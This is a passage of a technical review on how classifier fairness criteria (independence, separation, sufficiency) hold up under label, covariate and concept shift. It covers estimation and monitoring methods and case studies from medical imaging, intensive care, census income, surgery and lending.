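The first step is to estimate each group's new prevalence, π'. Under the assumption, the TPR and FPR measured in training still apply, so the only unknown in the formula for the acceptance rate is the prevalence:

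π' = (acceptance rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In Case 3, the estimated prevalence is (0.32 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.20. The estimator comes from *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018). It divides any error in the acceptance rate by TPR − FPR, so it works poorly for weak classifiers. With 500 people, the standard error of this estimate is about 3.5 points, but it would be about 21 points if TPR − FPR were 0.1.

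An alternative is expectation-maximization, which starts from a guess at the prevalence and corrects everyone's score to match it. The average corrected score becomes the next guess, and the process repeats. In Case 3, the estimate starts at 0.50, falls to 0.39 after one round and 0.32 after two, and eventually settles at 0.20. This method needs well-calibrated scores, meaning that each score matches the actual share of positive labels among the people who receive it.

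The second step applies the earlier Bayes' rule correction for a known prevalence to each group separately. In Case 3, the correction lowers a score of 0.8 to 0.5, which matches the new PPV.

With the prevalences known, the developer can also calculate the classifier's predictive values and its error rate in each group, which is

π'·(1 − TPR) + (1 − π')·FPR.

Asiaee and Aryan also bound the error of estimating the independence gap from the prevalences, but the developer does not need this estimate because they can count acceptances directly.

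The third step changes the thresholds to restore independence. For each of several possible acceptance rates, the algorithm finds the threshold in each group that would produce that rate. It then chooses the rate with the lowest estimated error. The score correction can affect only this choice, because it preserves the order of people within each group and so doesn't change who is accepted at a given rate.

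This fits the simulation in which new thresholds cut the acceptance gap to 0.020 after the groups' prevalences changed from 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 0.3. Equalizing acceptance rates without correcting the scores left almost the same gap, 0.023. Both methods lowered accuracy from about 83% to 81% and raised the gap in PPV from 0.14 to about 0.23. About 500 unlabeled cases per group were enough to bring the acceptance gap below 0.05.

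Asiaee and Aryan also resampled the Adult income data to create three prevalence shifts between men and women.

| Test prevalences of the two groups | Acceptance gap, original model | Acceptance gap, new thresholds | Accuracy, original model | Accuracy, new thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 and 0.25 | 0.149 | 0.004 | 85.5% | 85.0% |
| 0.15 and 0.40 | 0.189 | 0.013 | 84.6% | 82.1% |
| 0.08 and 0.45 | 0.216 | 0.006 | not given | 80.6% |

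The loss in accuracy is smallest where the prevalences are closest together. As in the simulation, the assumption was true by design. The paper also describes a test on medical-spending data that would use natural changes between years, but gives no results for it.

### When the assumption is false

If group B's inputs had shifted while the label probabilities for each input stayed the same, the method would still estimate a prevalence of 0.20 and a PPV of 0.50, when the true values are 0.39 and 0.80. It would also indicate that separation still holds, although the groups' true positive rates now differ by 0.15. In Case 1, it would detect no change. Asiaee and Aryan's paper refers readers to an appendix for a discussion of what happens when the model of the shift is wrong, but that appendix covers only sampling error.

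Unlabeled test data can sometimes rule out a pure prevalence shift. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) explains that under such a shift, the test inputs must be a mixture of the training inputs from positive and negative cases. In the one-input example, 80% of positive cases and 20% of negative cases have X=1, so between 20% and 80% of a group's test cases must have X=1. If only 10% did, the shift could not be purely one of prevalence.

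For richer inputs, *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* suggests reweighting the training cases to match the estimated prevalence, then testing whether the reweighted inputs have the same distribution as the test inputs. A developer can run this test within each group. For example, if intermediate blood readings are now more common than any mixture of the earlier sick and healthy patients could produce, the test could reveal that the disease has become milder.

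Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. Case 1 passes because its inputs have not changed, and the covariate shift in the table passes because its share of 32% is between 20% and 80%. To rule out these alternatives, the developer needs some test labels or good reasons to believe that P(X | Y,A) is stable.

### Predicting the model's errors

Another approach estimates the model's error rate on test data without estimating how common each label is. Garg and colleagues' method uses labeled data from the training domain to find a confidence cutoff such that the share of cases below it equals the model's error rate on those data. The share of test cases below the same cutoff is the estimated test error. Across several benchmark shifts, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, but the researchers' theorem implies that the method must fail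 under some shifts.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict the first one's errors. The second model can be quite inaccurate, so they use it only to separate cases with large errors from the rest:

1. Fit the second model on labeled cases that the first model did not train on.
2. On other labeled cases, choose a cutoff for the predicted error. The cutoff should catch as many large errors as possible while keeping the share of false flags below 20%.
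3. In the test domain, track the share of cases above the cutoff.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower confidence limit for large errors exceeds the upper limit from the training domain.

The confidence limits remain valid no matter how often the developer checks them, whereas an ordinary 5% test repeated every day would eventually raise a false alarm.

The researchers tested the method on US census data, using models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They trained a model on each state's 2014 data and applied it to the other states' data from 2014 to 2018. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. On average, it raised an alarm about 430 cases after a shift began. A simpler monitor that averaged the predicted errors detected only 1% of harmful shifts. Any increase in error, however small, counted as harmful, so some of the missed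 shifts may not have mattered much.

The guarantee against false alarms requires that cases with high predicted error but low actual error do not become more common. This condition held in only about half of the experiments, but in the others the increase was often less than one percentage point.

The second model's predictions can be wrong after concept shift because it learned which inputs lead to errors under the old labels. In Case 1, it would predict a 20% error rate for everyone both before and after the shift, even though group B's actual error rate has risen to 40%. The second model can also raise a false alarm. Suppose the first model used to make many errors on freelancers, but their repayment has since become easier to predict. If more freelancers apply, the predicted error rises while the actual error may fall.

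Fairness criteria can fail while the error rate stays the same, as in Case 3, so even an accurate prediction of the error rate would not show whether they hold. A developer could predict the error rate separately for each group, but that would not be enough to check separation, which compares errors among people with the same true label, because those labels are missing.

Other methods train a second classifier to agree with the first on the training data but disagree with it as much as possible on the test data. Extensive disagreement means that the training data don't settle how to classify the new cases. In Amoukou and colleagues' comparison on health survey data, an existing method of this kind detected 98% of harmful shifts, while theirs detected 74%. However, 60% of the existing method's alarms were false, compared with 4% of theirs. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment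 Without Labels* (2025) aims to avoid such false alarms by flagging a shift only if the inputs have changed and the model performs worse. This criterion excludes pure concept shift, in which the distribution of inputs stays the same.

### Monitoring a gap as labels arrive

Once labels start to arrive, a developer can calculate the fairness gap for each new batch of cases. A single batch is noisy, so a small lasting increase can be hard to see. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the increases over time. Hospitals use such charts to monitor surgeons' results, as *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes. If S_t is the gap in batch t and μ₀ is its normal average, the statistic is

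C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + S_t − μ₀ − κ).

The allowance κ keeps very small increases from accumulating, and the maximum stops a long good period from offsetting a later problem. The monitor raises an alarm when C_t reaches a threshold h. With κ = 0.005 and h = 0.31, a gap that stays 0.10 above normal adds 0.095 per batch and triggers an alarm in the fourth batch, while one that stays 0.02 above normal takes 21 batches. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection.

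In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) measured this trade-off on synthetic patients. They simulated 16 diseases three times each and divided each stream of patients into batches of 1,200. The gap was the larger of the differences in TPR and FPR between patients with commercial insurance and those with Medicaid or no insurance. From batch 20 onward, they lowered the scores of sick patients with Medicaid or no insurance. The threshold was a multiple of the gap's standard deviation in eight initial batches, but never less than 0.15.

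| Threshold, in standard deviations | Shifts detected | Mean delay when detected | False alarms | Batches per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 of 48 | 1.5 batches | 59 | 10 |
| 6 | 40 of 48 | 2.5 batches | 27 | 21 |
| 8 | 38 of 48 | 2.9 batches | 11 | 52 |

The results behind these averages differ widely between the three sets of simulated patients, each generated from its own random seed. At the middle threshold, all 27 false alarms came from one seed and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another. The seed with the missed shifts had the noisiest initial gaps, which raised its threshold and made the shift harder to detect. Roy and colleagues conclude that a threshold tuned on one population may not suit another, and they recommend no default. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) offers a sequential test with a guaranteed limit on the false-alarm rate.

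In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) took models from eight evaluations in areas such as criminal justice, lending and health care, adjusted each model's thresholds to equalize acceptance rates, and then applied a cumulative-sum monitor. The adjustment reduced the acceptance gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been above 0.2, but increased it in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been below 0.05.

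Narla then simulated a shift that moved each gap 60% of the way back to its original size. The monitor added up any excess over 0.11 and raised an alarm when the total passed 0.1. It flagged nine of the 21 models almost immediately, because the adjustment had never brought their gaps below 0.1. It flagged five others seven or eight steps into the shift and never flagged the remaining seven.

The simulation fixed the size of each shift, so these results show how the monitor behaves, not which models would become unfair in practice. For example, one lending model's gap had fallen only from 0.024 to 0.018, so the simulated shift could not bring it near 0.11. All five models flagged during the shift came from the same law-school data. The monitor tracked independence, which can be measured without labels, so the study did not test how the monitor performs when labels arrive late.

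For separation, the wait for labels adds to the monitor's own delay. If the monitor needed 2.5 batches to detect a shift, a lender that makes 1,200 decisions a month and waits 12 months for labels would get an alarm more than 14 months after the shift. The first labels can also be unrepresentative, because a default may become known within months, while full repayment is certain only when the loan ends. To avoid this bias, the lender can calculate the gap only for groups of loans that have all reached the end of their term.

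*Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) replayed COMPAS screenings from 2013 and 2014 in time order and monitored equalized odds. The monitor produced no result for the first two years, about as long as the whole period of screenings. The researchers consider this delay acceptable because such tools stay in use for a long time, but a court would have scored thousands of defendants before the first warning. Monitoring is more practical when outcomes are known quickly. *Emerging algorithmic bias* checked models of 30-day surgical outcomes every quarter and found that their fairness gaps drifted over time.

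## What happened when models met new hospitals, states and years

If a clinic in Colombia uses a model trained in the United States, its patients, diseases and photographs may all differ from those in the training data. Studies of such natural shifts measure how large fairness failures are in practice.

### Skin conditions in the United States and Colombia

Schrouff and colleagues trained a neural network to recognize 26 common skin conditions, plus a category for everything else, from one to six photographs per case and the patient's age and sex. The 12,024 training cases came from a teledermatology service with 17 sites in two US states. The researchers tested ten versions of the network on 1,924 other cases from the same service and on 1,843 cases from Colombia. They counted a prediction as correct if the true condition was among the network's three most likely answers.

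| Age | Accuracy, US | Accuracy, Colombia | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5% | 81.9% | 6.7 |
| 30–44 | 88.4% | 80.2% | 8.2 |
| 45–64 | 88.9% | 74.7% | 14.2 |
| 65–89 | 87.8% | 69.0% | 18.9 |

The largest gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points in the US and 12.86 points in Colombia. Overall accuracy fell from 88.5% in the US to 79.4% in Colombia, but the Colombian figure includes 544 children. The network had trained only on adults, yet its accuracy was 85.3% for Colombian children and 76.9% for Colombian adults.

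The published margins of error cover differences between the ten versions of the network but not the uncertainty from which patients were sampled. The Colombian data contain 226 patients aged 65 or over and 314 under 30, so a 95% confidence interval for the gap between them runs from about 5 to 20 points. The gap grew by 12 points from one country to the other, more than chance would normally produce.

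Accuracy is related to separation but is not itself one of the three fairness criteria. For each condition, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases that the network recognizes. A group's accuracy is the average of these rates, weighted by how common each condition is in the group. The network could therefore be less accurate for older Colombians simply because they more often have conditions that are hard to recognize. The results for single conditions suggest that this is not the whole explanation. In Colombia, the network recognized seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, more often in older patients than in younger ones, but it did not do so in the US data. These comparisons involve small numbers of patients.

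The failure also depended on the attribute. The gap between women and men was about 1 point in both countries, but its direction reversed. The largest gap between skin types was 6 points in the US and 5.5 in Colombia, but only 53 US test cases had one of the two darkest types.

The researchers' reweighted tests found a compound shift:

- The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 instead of 40.
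- Among people of the same age and sex, 3 of the 27 conditions differed in prevalence.
- Among people with the same condition, age and sex, the photographs differed. For older women with seborrheic keratosis, the median case had three photographs in the US and five in Colombia, though only 18 Colombian cases were of this kind.

So none of the conditions that guarantee transfer holds. The researchers did not test for concept shift, because in their causal graph the disease causes the image. When both prevalence and appearance change, Bayes' rule implies that P(Y | X,A) normally changes too, but the tests don't measure by how much.

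The second test domain was 21,661 cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. Accuracy there was 87.5% for patients under 30 and 66.2% for those aged 65 or over, a gap of 21 points. The tests detected a difference in prevalence for 25 of the 27 conditions. Part of the contrast with Colombia comes from sample size, since much smaller changes are detectable with twelve times as many cases. The labeling procedures also differed, as several clinicians supplied the US labels, while biopsies confirmed some of the Australian ones.

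Schrouff and colleagues made the training data more varied by adding the Australian cases, then tested the new model in Colombia. Overall performance in the two domains became more similar, but the age gap in Colombia barely changed, going from 11.5 to 11.4 points when counting only the model's first answer. Combining the two sources also introduced new differences between the training data and the Colombian data, such as in how common skin cancers were.

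### From general to specialist intensive care

The other case comes from a single medical center in Boston. Schrouff and colleagues used records from 2001 to 2012 to predict, from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care, whether the patient would stay more than three days. The training domain was 17,641 patients in the medical, surgical and trauma units, with a tenth of them held out for testing. The test domain was 10,442 patients in two cardiac units.

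The accuracy gap between women and men grew from about 1 percentage point to 2.7, and the gap in their rates of positive predictions grew from 0.002 to 0.016. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 78.6% to 79.7%, so a developer who monitored only that figure would have missed both changes.

The accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both domains, but it did not affect the same groups. In the general units, the model was 5.2 points less accurate for patients aged 45 to 64 than for those under 30. In the cardiac units, it was 0.7 points more accurate for the older group. Comparing only the size of the gap can therefore miss a change in which group is worse off.

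The researchers then adjusted the model's predictions to remove the age gaps in the training domain. They made one version for independence and one for separation, which they measured by averaging the gaps in true and false positive rates.

| Gap between age groups | Training domain, corrected | Test domain, original model | Test domain, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.00001 | 0.066 | 0.078 |
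| Separation | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy, after the correction for separation | 0.8 points | 7 points | 11.4 points |

The correction for separation almost eliminated the separation gap where the researchers fitted it, but tripled the gap in the cardiac units. The correction for independence had no detectable benefit in the test domain, because the change in the independence gap was within the margin of error.

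A correction offsets a particular pattern of differences between groups, so it can do harm when that pattern changes. Suppose a model's TPR in training is 0.70 in one group and 0.75 in another, and a developer lowers the first group's threshold until both are 0.75. If the uncorrected rates in the test domain are 0.78 and 0.73, the lower threshold raises the first to about 0.83 and widens the gap from 0.05 to 0.10. The reversal in accuracy for patients aged 45 to 64 suggests that something similar happened in the cardiac units, although the paper does not report error rates for each age group.

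The tests again found a compound shift. Patients in the cardiac units were older, and 65% of them were men, compared with 50% in the general units. After adjustment for age and sex, 5 of 30 earlier illnesses differed in frequency. After further adjustment for those illnesses, the treatments differed as well (p = 0.015). But once the researchers had also adjusted for treatments, they detected no difference in laboratory results and vital signs (p = 0.45) or in the share of long stays (p = 0.18).

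#### What the missing signal can mean

The label's relation to its causes may have been the same in all units, and fairness could still have failed through covariate shift within groups. In that case, the cardiac units had a different mix of patients of each age, but there was no concept shift.

The test may also have been too weak to detect a change, because few patients in one kind of unit had close counterparts in the other. The researchers illustrate the comparison with men over 65 who had a solid tumor and were receiving drugs to support their circulation, of whom 55 were in the general units and 16 in the cardiac ones. If about half of these men stayed for more than three days, the share who did so would have to differ between the two kinds of unit by about 28 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.

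The test also compares averages, so opposite changes can cancel out, as in Case 1 of the one-input example. If older patients now stayed longer than expected from their records and younger patients left sooner, the gap between age groups would change, but the test could miss these changes.

The test for long stays also adjusted only for demographics, illnesses and treatments, although the model's inputs included laboratory results and vital signs. Even with high statistical power, a test of this design could not determine whether the label's distribution given all the inputs had changed.

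There is a clinical reason to expect that P(Y | X) differed between the domains. The model's inputs did not include why a patient was in intensive care, which Schrouff and colleagues consider a main driver of all the other variables. Someone recovering from planned heart surgery and someone with pneumonia can have the same age, history and drugs but different chances of leaving within three days. If heart surgery patients are more common in the cardiac units, P(Y | X) will differ there even though no individual's prognosis has changed.

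The p-value of 0.18 therefore does not show that concept shift was absent. The researchers advise using their tests to find problematic parts of the data, not to certify that a part is stable. The proposed remedy of dropping every feature that violates the conditions for transfer would leave the intensive-care model with no features under the causal graph they found.

### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

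In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and asked whether the models that were fairer there were also fairer elsewhere. The models predicted an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or "no finding", meaning a healthy image. The training methods included ordinary training and five designed to improve fairness or robustness. The researchers tested the models on five other X-ray collections from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

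The researchers grouped patients by age, race, sex, or sex and race together. For each task, they compared the groups' rates of the error that leaves a sick patient without care. For a disease, this rate is the share of cases the model misses. For "no finding", it is the false positive rate (FPR), the share of sick patients whom the model declares healthy. The comparison therefore covers only one of the two error rates that separation requires to be equal across groups.

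In the Boston data, ordinary models missed an enlarged heart about 20 percentage points more often in one age group than in another. Several fairness training methods closed this gap with little loss of performance, but a smaller gap in error rates often came with a larger gap in calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk. For the "no finding" label and age groups, the two gaps had a correlation of −0.85. Perfect calibration in every group would imply sufficiency for the score, so this trade-off is an example of the conflict between separation and sufficiency.

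For each of 16 combinations of task and attribute, the researchers then calculated how strongly a model's gap in Boston correlated with its gap elsewhere.

- For fluid around the lungs and age, the correlation was 0.98, so a developer who chose the fairest model in Boston would also have chosen well for the other hospitals.
- For a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so the fairer models in Boston tended to be the less fair ones elsewhere.
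- Five of the 16 correlations were negative, and three others were positive but below 0.5.

Overall performance carried over much more reliably than fairness, with a high correlation in every combination. So even when a developer has good reason to expect a model to stay accurate in a new hospital, they may have little reason to expect it to stay fair.

#### Splitting the test gap

Yang and colleagues explain a gap in the test domain with a simple identity. For two groups,

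test gap = training gap + change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate.

They apply it to a model trained at Stanford to predict "no finding" and tested on the Boston data. At Stanford, the FPRs of women and men differed by 0.1 points. In Boston, the rate was 3.9 points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men, widening the gap to 3.2 points. (The paper prints the initial gap with a minus sign, but the figures add up to 3.2 only if it is positive.) A false positive here is a sick patient declared healthy, so the change harmed both groups, with most of the added harm falling on women.

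Across the other tasks and attributes, the unequal effect of the shift was also a significant part of the test gap, and eliminating the training gap would not change that part.

The identity holds for any shift, so it cannot identify the cause. "No finding" applied to 10% of the Stanford images and 40% of the Boston ones, but this difference cannot explain the rise in FPR by itself, because a change only in each group's prevalence does not alter a fixed classifier's error rates. Either sick patients' X-rays differed between the hospitals, perhaps because the patients had other illnesses, or the classifier changed. The classifier may have changed because the researchers chose decision thresholds separately for each dataset. If they did so for the test data as well, part of the rise in both groups may come from a new threshold. They did not measure concept shift.

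#### Choosing a model without test data

If the fairest model in training is a poor choice, developers need another rule for choosing one. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules across 42 combinations of test dataset, task and attribute, considering only models that performed well in Boston. For each rule, they measured how much larger the chosen model's test gap was than the smallest test gap among the models.

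Choosing the model whose internal features contained the least information about the patient's group gave smaller test gaps, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest training gap. Among training methods, the domain-adversarial network (DANN) did best. It removed information about the demographic group rather than the environment, which makes the features more independent of the group.

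This does not contradict the result that independence puts no limit on concept shift, because Yang and colleagues measured whether a fairness gap stayed small, not whether the relation between label and features became more stable. A plausible explanation is that a model without group information cannot rely on links between group and disease that hold in only one hospital.

The evidence for the rule is weaker than its published p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ suggests. A rank test on 42 results per rule cannot produce a p-value that small. The researchers probably computed it from the 1,000 random resamples they drew to estimate uncertainty, and they could have made it even smaller by drawing more.

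The paper also examines skin and eye images, but only within a single dataset for each, so these results don't show whether fairness transfers to a new domain. The age gap in missed retinal disease was 43 points, while the gaps for skin images were below 2 points.

### Income and other records across states

*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) built new prediction tasks from US census surveys to replace the Adult dataset, which uses data from 1994. The tasks cover income, employment, health, transportation and housing in every state over several years. When income models trained in one state were tested in another, their accuracy and fairness gaps varied unpredictably from state to state. Adjusting a model to meet a fairness criterion in one state did not ensure that it met the criterion elsewhere.

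Concept shift is likely in this task because the model's inputs don't include local wages. A teacher with a given age, degree and working week may earn more than $50,000 in one state and less in another. If this difference in pay mainly affected jobs held mostly by one sex, the model's error rates would change by different amounts for men and women.

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained 86,000 model configurations on five tabular datasets and split each loss of performance into a part due to changes in the inputs and a part due to changes in P(Y | X). Changes in P(Y | X) were the most common kind of shift and the main cause of the loss in 80% of 169 pairs of training and test domains.

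Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, extended this work to 7,650 pairs of states, 2,550 for each of three tasks. They attribute how common concept shift is in tabular data to missing variables. An X-ray contains most of what a radiologist needs to label it, so its label tends to be the same everywhere, but a census record omits much of what determines a person's income, and the omitted factors differ between states. In intensive care, the reason for admission is another such factor.

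Both studies measured predictive performance, not fairness. They show that the shift most dangerous to separation and sufficiency is common in tabular data, but they don't show how often it affects one group more than another. As in Case 2, a model can lose much of its accuracy without any new fairness gap.

A little data from the new state can recover some of the accuracy. Zeng and colleagues used a language model to turn each record into a list of numbers, trained a small network on these, and then adjusted the network with 32 labeled cases from the test state. This raised performance at predicting public health insurance by 1.2 points on average and by 5.4 points in the 500 worst pairs of states. A developer could not check separation with so few cases, because if a third of the 32 have positive labels and the two groups are equally large, each group's TPR would be estimated from about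 five people.

#### Evidence for changes in prevalence

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) tested 19 types of model on 15 real tasks, chosen because well-tuned models lose accuracy on them in the test domain. The loss ranged from about 1 percentage point for predicting income in a new region to 34 points for predicting pupils' answers in new schools. A model's accuracy in the training domain and the change in the share of positive labels explained 99% of the variation in test accuracy.

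This finding is compatible with frequent concept shift, but the overall share of positive labels can also change through new inputs or a prevalence shift within groups, and the three kinds of shift threaten different fairness criteria. Gardner and colleagues call their results on the kinds of shift exploratory, and they did not analyze fairness gaps.

In a few of the tasks, the domains are social groups, so the loss of accuracy between domains is also a gap between groups. In the diabetes task, the training and test data contain people of different races, and accuracy falls by 4.5 points. In the task on deaths in intensive care, the domains differ by type of insurance, and accuracy falls by 6.3 points.

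### Ten years of surgery on US veterans

The distribution of a model's input data can change over time even when the model is used in the same place. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025) examined models for 1.74 million operations on US veterans. The researchers trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on operations from 2013 to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They then checked the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black with white patients and women with men.

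The models' error rates already differed by sex in 2013. Sensitivity was 14 percentage points lower for women than for men for readmission and 18 points lower for pneumonia, but the false positive rate was also 9 to 13 points lower for women. The differences in positive predictive value were below 3 points and could be due to chance. Differences between Black and white patients were small.

In the following years, several gaps changed:

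- For pneumonia, false alarms became more common among all patients, but more so among Black patients, and a racial gap opened.
- For all three outcomes, the gap in false alarms between women and men widened.
- For pneumonia and death, the gap in calibration between women and men narrowed. In the pneumonia model this happened because predictions for men got worse while those for women stayed about the same.

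The pneumonia model thus became less fair to the two sexes by one measure and fairer by another, and the apparent improvement helped nobody.

The researchers did not measure concept shift, but the rise in false alarms rules out a pure prevalence shift. The recorded inputs for patients without complications must have changed. These patients may have been sicker than before, or hospitals may have recorded more of their illnesses. For instance, the share of cases with recorded kidney failure rose from 11.5% in 2013 to 14.6% in the later period.

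#### Updating the models

The study also tested whether routine maintenance keeps a model fair. A monitor tracked calibration in the whole population and triggered an update when calibration deteriorated. This led to two updates of the mortality model, six of the readmission model and four of the pneumonia model.

The updates improved calibration, but their effect on fairness varied by outcome. For readmission, they returned the gap in false alarms between women and men almost to its original size. For death, they removed part of the increase in that gap, and for pneumonia they had no detectable effect on it. They also improved the pneumonia model's calibration more for men than for women, which brought back a calibration gap that had been narrowing.

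The updating method helps explain this. Each update recalibrated all patients' scores together, and men accounted for 91% of the operations. Such recalibration usually keeps patients in the same order of risk, so with a fixed cutoff it acts like moving a single threshold for the whole population and cannot undo a change that affected only one group.

Even with 1.74 million operations, some changes would be hard to detect. About 3,700 women had surgery in a typical quarter, and fewer than 40 of them died within 30 days. If the true TPR is 80%, an estimate from 40 deaths has a standard error of over 6 percentage points. The false alarm rate is much easier to track because nearly all patients survive. The researchers also tested many trends without correcting for multiple tests, and they describe the study as exploratory.

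### Lending over time

Comparable evidence on credit scoring is scarce. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (John, 2025) reports yearly fairness gaps for 2015 to 2024, but the data are simulated and include an artificial recession in 2020 and 2021. The racial gap in positive predictions ranged from about 0.01 to 0.03 and the gap in true positive rates from about 0.01 to 0.08, with the largest changes during the recession.

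A gap of 0.03 is large relative to this model's TPR, because the model made very few positive predictions. Its F1 score, which combines TPR and positive predictive value, was generally below 0.07. If its positive predictions were at least as reliable as random ones, it caught no more than about 5% of defaulters, a TPR of 0.05.

John tracked the inputs and the default rate, which rose from about 15% to over 23%. Despite its title, the study does not measure concept shift as a change in P(Y | X). Each year, a new model trained on all earlier years replaced the old one, so the results concern the fairness of successive models, not whether one model stays fair.

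### Faces in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches

*Face4FairShifts* contains 100,000 face images in four visual styles. The differences between styles, such as photograph and cartoon, are natural in that nobody altered the images to create them, although the researchers chose the styles. They trained models on three styles to predict whether a person was elderly, tested them on the fourth, and averaged the results over the four possible test styles.

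In a comparison of six recent methods designed or adapted to keep a model fair in unseen domains, accuracy ranged from 74% to 83% with gender as the sensitive attribute and from 69% to 75% with race.

| Sensitive attribute | Independence gap in new styles | Separation gap in new styles |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.12 to 0.16 | 0.13 to 0.16 |
| Race (Black or not) | 0.16 to 0.18 | 0.14 to 0.18 |

None of the methods came close to satisfying either criterion. The paper does not give the same models' gaps on the styles they trained on, so it is uncertain how much of each gap the new style caused. In a separate experiment that mixed all four styles in both training and testing, the independence gaps were 0.07 to 0.09 for gender and 0.14 to 0.16 for race. That suggests that a new style widened the gap for gender and changed it little for race, but the comparison is rough because the separate experiment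 used other methods.

The researchers measured how much the images differ between styles and found larger differences than in earlier collections of faces. They also found that the association between attributes such as age and gender varies by style. They did not measure whether the labels mean the same thing in each style. At least three people labeled each image, and the majority label was used, but annotators may need different cues to call a cartoon character elderly than to call a photographed person elderly, which would be a concept shift.

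### Studies that measure both quantities

Hardly any of this research measures a fairness gap and a change in P(Y | X) on the same data.

| Study | Domains | Fairness gap | Change in P(Y \| X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schrouff and colleagues, skin | Countries | Measured | Not tested directly |
| Schrouff and colleagues, intensive care | Hospital units | Measured | Weak test, with some inputs left out |
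| Yang and colleagues | Hospitals | Measured | Not measured |
| Ding and colleagues | States | Measured | Not measured |
| *Emerging algorithmic bias* | Years | Measured | Not measured |
| *Face4FairShifts* | Visual styles | Measured | Not measured |
| John (simulated data) | Years | Measured | Not measured |
| Liu and colleagues | Mostly places | Not measured | Measured |
| Zeng and colleagues | States | Not measured | Measured |

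Chen and colleagues came closest to an exception when they checked their bounds on census data from 2014 to 2018. They measured fairness gaps and also tested whether the inputs or the label had shifted more. But they ran that test on the whole population, while a fairness gap depends on how the shift differs between groups.

Medical researchers have had strong reasons to study fairness, but their inputs are images or thousands of clinical variables, which make P(Y | X) very hard to estimate. Researchers who work with census records can estimate it more easily, but they have mostly studied accuracy.

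A study of census data could test directly whether each kind of shift breaks the fairness criteria that theory predicts it will break. The records include sex, race and income for every state over many years, and the decomposition that Cai and colleagues applied to employment models would also work within each demographic group.
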